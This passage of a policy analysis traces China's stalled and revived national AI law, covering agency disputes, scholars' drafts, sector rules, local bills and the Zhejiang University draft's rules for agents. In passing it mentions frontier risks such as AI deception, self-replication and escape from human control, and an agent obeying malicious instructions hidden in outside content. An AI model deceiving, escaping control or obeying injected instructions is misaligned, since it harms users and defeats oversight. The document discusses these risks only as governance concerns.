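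All of that is inference. No public evidence shows that a dispute between agencies delayed the AI law. The NPC committees sometimes mention such disputes in their reports. In those for 2025, they noted that the agriculture and finance ministries wanted an agricultural insurance law, while the financial regulator thought it was too early. Changhao's summary of the 2024 reports includes a disagreement over the powers of prosecutors, but nothing comparable on the AI law. This is only weak evidence that there was no dispute, because agencies can easily keep a quarrel out of a published report.

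Overlapping powers do not necessarily stop a law, either. The legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law without ending the overlap that Shi described. An NPC committee also formed a team with 18 other agencies, including the CAC, to draft the digital economy promotion law. The team started work in May 2024 but had not submitted a bill by the end of that year.

### Lawyers disagreed about the need for one law

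After the State Council changed its wording, Zhang Linghan, the lead author of the Scholars' Draft, defended the change in two essays, one in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and one in Legal Daily. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, Zhang argued that the approach was evolving and had not stalled, that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints, and that AI requires changes across the legal system that a single new law could not make. Zhang suggested that legislators could add AI provisions to laws they were already revising, such as provisions on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law, while regulators could issue small, targeted rules. Zhang expected comprehensive legislation to come eventually.

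Zhang (2024), in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI Law does China need?"), recommended a law of general provisions, aimed at promoting development, that the state would then complete step by step. Zhang's 2025 essays instead put specific changes before the general law. Zhang may have changed position, or may have presented favorably a decision that others had made. Either way, Zhang was interpreting the new wording after the State Council had chosen it, so the essays are weak evidence of the reasons for that choice.

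Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS drafting team, took nearly the opposite view in a journal article in late 2025, treating the overlap between agencies as a reason to pass a comprehensive law soon. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou described the existing framework as a fragmented mix of broad principles, sector-specific rules and low-level regulations. Zhou said agencies implemented it weakly and coordinated poorly, and that their authority was often unclear. Zhou rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later, because the risks are systemic, and added that a law would give China more influence over international rules. Zhou wanted the law to cover a system's whole life, from design to retirement, and to keep AI from improperly expanding the power of the state or of companies.

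Zhou also proposed that, once such a law is in place, the State Council should be able to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. Zhou cited warnings by leading AI scientists that systems far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with human interests, could threaten human survival. The conditions for using the power would have to be strict, to prevent abuse. Suspension was a side issue in the article, but the proposal goes well beyond version 1.0 of the CASS Model Law, under which a regulator could order a company to suspend an activity but the State Council had no such emergency power.

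In mid-2025, Concordia AI largely accepted Zhang's reading, writing in its newsletter that the law "remains on the table" but that policymakers seemed to be putting quick, needs-based regulation first. By December it was less confident, and said in a comment on Zhou's article that mixed official signals left both the timing and the likelihood of a national law uncertain. Zhou conceded in the article that China's lawyers had reached no consensus on whether the country needed a comprehensive law at present.

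There is some evidence that the lack of consensus among scholars reached decision-makers, since views also differed among the NPC's own committees. The committee responsible for science promised in its reports for both 2023 and 2024 to press for faster drafting, although the repeated promise may have been routine. Zhou Guangquan, who is both a senior member of another NPC committee and the dean of Tsinghua University's law school, saw no urgency.

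MLex reports that Zhou Guangquan was also reluctant to adopt the European Union's risk-based approach to regulating AI systems. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI had noticed that the negative list in the CASS Model Law somewhat resembled that approach. An official could therefore favour a national AI law in principle and still dislike the CASS Model Law, the most developed proposal for one.

### Chinese laws often take many years

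The Personal Information Protection Law took effect sixteen years after the scholars' draft of 2005. Graham Webster wrote in his introduction to the DigiChina forum that changes in technology and the surrounding law had made that draft outdated by the late 2010s. Other bills have moved just as slowly. A government agency began drafting a law on the defence industry in 2015, and at the end of 2024 an NPC committee was still asking for faster progress. The police ministry published a draft law on detention centres in 2017 and seven years later was still preparing a version for the State Council's review, according to Changhao.

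By this standard, two years without an official draft of the AI law is unremarkable. Global Times noted in its coverage of the Scholars' Draft that two or three scholars' drafts usually appear before China passes an important law. The CAC, a regulator, took only three months to finalize its draft rules on generative AI, but departmental rules do not have to go through the legislature.

In the DigiChina forum of August 2023, two months after the State Council first listed the law, Jason Zhou predicted a "likely lengthy and complicated process". He and the other contributors foresaw obstacles, but they were writing too early to explain a stall. A contributor to DigiChina's later *Forum* on technology in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, wrote that the Chinese state often puts off sweeping legislation until problems are visible, systematic and politically important. It did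 so with the early internet industry and has taken a similar approach to generative AI. The contributor added that when the state finally acts, the sudden change can frighten investors.

The usual slowness of lawmaking could alone explain why the AI law had no official draft in 2025. But it does not explain well why the law's title disappeared, because twelve other bills on the 2023 preparatory list were still in preparation under their own names in 2025.

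## What did China do instead, and has the law come back?

From 2025 on, Chinese regulators issued more rules for particular uses of AI, and the legislature began adding AI clauses to existing laws. *AI Trends For 2026*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the result as a patchwork of sector rules, technical standards and operational requirements. In 2026 the State Council returned to the idea of a general law but had published no draft by early November.

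### Rules on labels, data, ethics and companions

In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect that September. Companies must put a visible label on generated content that could mislead the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check the metadata and tell users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user can get output without the visible label by accepting responsibility for labelling it, but the company must then keep a record for at least six months.

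Three national standards on the security of generative AI followed in April 2025 and took effect in November. They list 31 risks in five groups, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial misconduct. Providers should filter training data for these risks, monitor users' prompts and test the model's output against numerical benchmarks. The standards are officially only recommended, but companies must submit their keyword lists and test sets when they register a service, so AI Safety in China regards the standards as requirements in practice. The standards body cut the required share of "security annotations", the labelled examples meant to make a model safer, from 30% of the total in its draft to 3%, although providers must use at least 200 examples for each risk.

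In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the article has been in force since January 2026. *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025) quotes a legislative spokesman who said the revision would respond to new problems that AI creates online. Under Article 20 the state will support AI research, provide data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen safety supervision. AI Safety in China (2025) noted that the article creates no new duties for developers. Legal 500 sees it as a legislative basis for later rules on AI, although it is uncertain how strict a duty agencies could base on such a general clause.

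Two sets of departmental rules from April 2026 do bind companies. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes both. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued the ethics review measures on 2 April. The measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit". An institution can pay a service centre to do the review instead. Certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts, which the same centre may not carry out.

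CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. According to its summary, the committees' task is to confirm that a technology endangers neither human life nor the social order under the Communist Party. Unlike the 2023 rules on generative AI, the measures apply to research that a company never offers to the public. However, they rely heavily on self-supervision, since a company can use its own committee. Two state institutes have yet to write the supporting standards for assessing risks.

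The rules on AI companions, which the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April, took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt tools such as tutoring bots. If a user seems at risk of suicide, for example, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation, which would have been hard for large services. The agencies were stricter about children. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, need a parent's consent for users under 14, and must build separate modes for different age groups.

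### Frontier risks remain largely uncovered

None of these measures specifically requires developers to test for frontier risks, which are dangers posed by the most capable models, such as helping with biological weapons or escaping human control. The 31 risks listed in the final standards of April 2025 still do not include deception, self-replication or weapons. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 published guidelines for AI emergencies that set four levels of severity and a procedure for reporting significant incidents to regulators. According to *AI Safety in China*, the guidelines briefly mention AI-assisted cyberattacks but do not cover loss of control.

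Some government advisers may have thought such risks too remote. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Other advisers were more worried. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who lead the CASS and CUPL drafting teams, wrote a 2025 article in Science with co-authors from companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. They observed that Chinese rules focus on AI services and exempt research and the open-source release of models. They considered this good for innovation but recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because someone could misuse an open one to cause extreme harm.

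Official concern grew in 2026. TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents that identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. It dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, but also covered ways to limit an agent's autonomy and let people intervene. In July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control" and called for laws, monitoring and early warning. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American institute MIRI that collects evidence that China is willing to cooperate on AI risks. In September China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks, according to AI Safety in China (2026). Neither the speech nor the regulator's warning was binding on developers, so the gap in the rules remained.

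### Existing laws and local bills as a testing ground

An amendment to an existing law can create real duties, as a bill on road traffic shows. The justice minister, He Rong, presented a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law to the NPC Standing Committee on 25 August 2026, as People's Daily reported in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026). Before a self-driving car could use public roads, it would have to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules, and its owner would have to register it. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the car's traffic violations and could not exaggerate its abilities in advertising. Zhang Linghan had suggested adding AI provisions to this law a year earlier.

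Local legislatures are trying out broader rules. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted the first local AI regulations in 2022. By October 2026, bills in Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached a first review, and Guangzhou's was about to have its third. Hangzhou and Guangdong province had asked for public comments on theirs, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in Xinhua's news weekly 瞭望.

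The local bills are meant to promote the industry, but they contain more specific safety rules than those of 2022. Jiangsu's bill would let people demand an understandable explanation of algorithmic decisions that affect them in fields such as health care, finance and justice. Hangzhou's would require companies to assess whether their algorithms are fair and to tell users about the algorithms' limitations. It is also meant to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs. The Nanjing and Hangzhou bills would allow supervised trials of new technologies whose risks are uncertain.

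Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, devoted a chapter of its draft AI rules to open-source AI, a national first according to *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (黄, 2026). The draft includes a liability exemption for open-source data and a graded assessment of open-source safety. It would also moderately widen the use of copyrighted works for training.

Most of these bills were not yet in force, so they gave national lawmakers little experience to learn from. Shenzhen's regulation is old enough for the city's legislature to have inspected how it works. The inspectors found that officials had to some extent put more effort into announcing possible uses of AI than into making them happen. Experts and local officials told 瞭望 that only national legislation could settle matters such as responsibility for harm, citizens' rights and supervision across regions.

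### The law returns to the agenda

The official statements of early 2026 were cautious, promising research on AI legislation but not a bill. On 9 March the NPC Standing Committee promised to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that He Rong said during the same annual session that the government would speed up its own research.

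The State Council's legislative plan, released on 11 May, went further. It called for 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法, "speeding up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI", as quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). It also called for faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights and security, and on important uses of AI.

The NPC Standing Committee published its 2026 legislative plan on the same day and left AI among the preparatory items, in the phrase it had used since 2024. According to *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the committee's leaders had approved the plan in principle in December and revised it on 20 April, so they had recently had a chance to give AI a higher priority.

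The State Council listed a draft AI law in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it mentioned only "legislative work". China's later reference to "comprehensive legislation" is a clear step up from that. The phrase is not the title of a bill, and though it most naturally means one general law, it could also mean a coordinated set of laws. *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean for future*, Phoebe Zhang's article in the South China Morning Post, overstates the change by reporting that China had confirmed for the first time that it was drawing up a "comprehensive law" on AI.

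A promise to legislate faster is not strong evidence by itself that the law is coming back. The State Council also called for faster AI-related legislation in a national security white paper on 12 May 2025, according to AI Safety in China, but two days later Xinhua reported on the legislative plan, which no longer named an AI law.

But more officials repeated the promise in 2026. At a press conference in May, vice justice minister Wu Zeng said the government would speed up work on comprehensive AI legislation and on a law for the low-altitude economy, according to the Chinese website of Global Times. A year earlier, agencies had been in no hurry to draft the low-altitude law, so the government may have become more willing to legislate for new industries in general.

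On 31 July NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said the commission would speed up the legislative process for the 人工智能法, the "AI Law", as Securities Times reported in *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). The law's name had reappeared in an official's reported remarks, but not in a legislative plan. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster "foundational, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法) to provide the main structure of China's AI rules. The science ministry had previously led the drafting. The NDRC officials' remarks in 2026 may mean that the commission had gained a larger role, but they do not establish that it had taken over.

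None of the bills that People's Daily described from the NPC Standing Committee's August session was an AI law. The next session opened on 2 November, according to People's Daily, and two days later Caixin wrote that China still had no national AI law.

### Are conditions ripe for a law?

In April 2026, a month before the State Council released its plan, two articles in state media opposed a unified national law. According to AI Safety in China, the articles argued that conditions "are not ripe" and that a systematic AI law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

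The same month, scholars at Nanjing University released a draft that partly meets this objection. Their "AI Basic Law" is 13 pages long, compared with around 30 for each of the two older drafts, and leaves the details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had proposed a basic law and three parallel statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. The draft bans uses such as large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors (Article 25). It treats AI as high-risk if it affects, for instance, people's safety, their fundamental rights or critical infrastructure (Article 26). It also sets out separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users (Articles 29 to 36).

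A short law is easier to keep up to date, because ministries can change the detailed rules without going back to the legislature. But companies would depend on rules that nobody has written yet, as they would under the negative list in the CASS Model Law.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, defended a slower approach in an interview with Legal Daily on 3 July, two months after the State Council had called for speed. Zhi said China should start with laws for particular fields and pass a unified one when the time is right. Before then, Zhi said, lawmakers must understand how AI develops, know enough about its uses in industry to decide what to regulate and how strictly, and have a firm grasp of the existing rules and how regulators apply them.

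The tests are sensible, but Zhi set no threshold for passing them. How AI develops may become harder to understand as progress speeds up, so opponents of a law could use that test to postpone it indefinitely. Some of Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years also call for more than departmental rules. They include putting algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessments on a higher legal footing and settling how developers, providers and users share liability.

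Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University Law School, suggested in the same interview that legislators focus on a general framework. It would identify the values everyone in the industry must take seriously, and settle who makes which decisions and by what procedure. His proposal is closer to the Nanjing draft than to either of the older drafts.

### The Zhejiang University draft

Zhejiang University released a more detailed proposal on 24 September 2026, with 99 articles in eight chapters. According to Red Star News in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), the drafters cut it from 174 articles while also working on two local bills for Hangzhou, and visited more than 20 companies. Scholars told Caixin's Chinese website (财新网) in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) that the proposal responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small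 firms.

The draft is based on the idea that AI becomes dangerous when its abilities do not match its task. Regulators would rate a system's capacity to act on four levels, from assisting people to carrying out tasks autonomously. They would also rate its "cognitive maturity", which includes accuracy, robustness and the ability to notice errors, on four levels. Tasks would fall into three levels of impact, and those that affect matters such as health, liberty, employment or public safety would be presumed to have high impact. A system that can act continuously but cannot reliably notice its errors would be a poor match for a task on which someone's safety depends, though it might still suit simpler work.

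The assessment applies to a particular version, use and environment, so a company would have to repeat it when any of these changed. This approach is more flexible than a fixed list of risky products, but it may be harder to apply. The three scales allow 48 combinations. Sun Xiaoxia, who presented the theory, said the team still had to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch.

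Version 2.0 followed on 7 November with rules for AI agents. In *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, 杨 (2026) explains that an agent asked only to compare prices at two restaurants would not be allowed to place an order. For payments and other actions that could cause serious or irreversible harm, the user would have to confirm the action or set limits in advance. Users could stop a task halfway, although this would not automatically cancel an order already placed.

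The draft also treats a user's permission as separate from a platform's. A food delivery platform that lets its own agent place orders through an interface could not refuse a competitor's agent without good reason, but a platform with no such interface would not have to create one. If an agent made a costly mistake, the companies involved would be liable according to their fault, their control over the system and their part in causing the loss. The company that dealt directly with the user would have to accept the complaint even if it blamed another firm's model. Companies would normally have 15 working days to respond to a user's request for relevant records they hold.

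These rules mainly address commercial disputes and ordinary security failures, such as an agent obeying malicious instructions hidden in outside content. The team added them six weeks after its first version, which lends some support to the argument that a detailed AI law could quickly become outdated.
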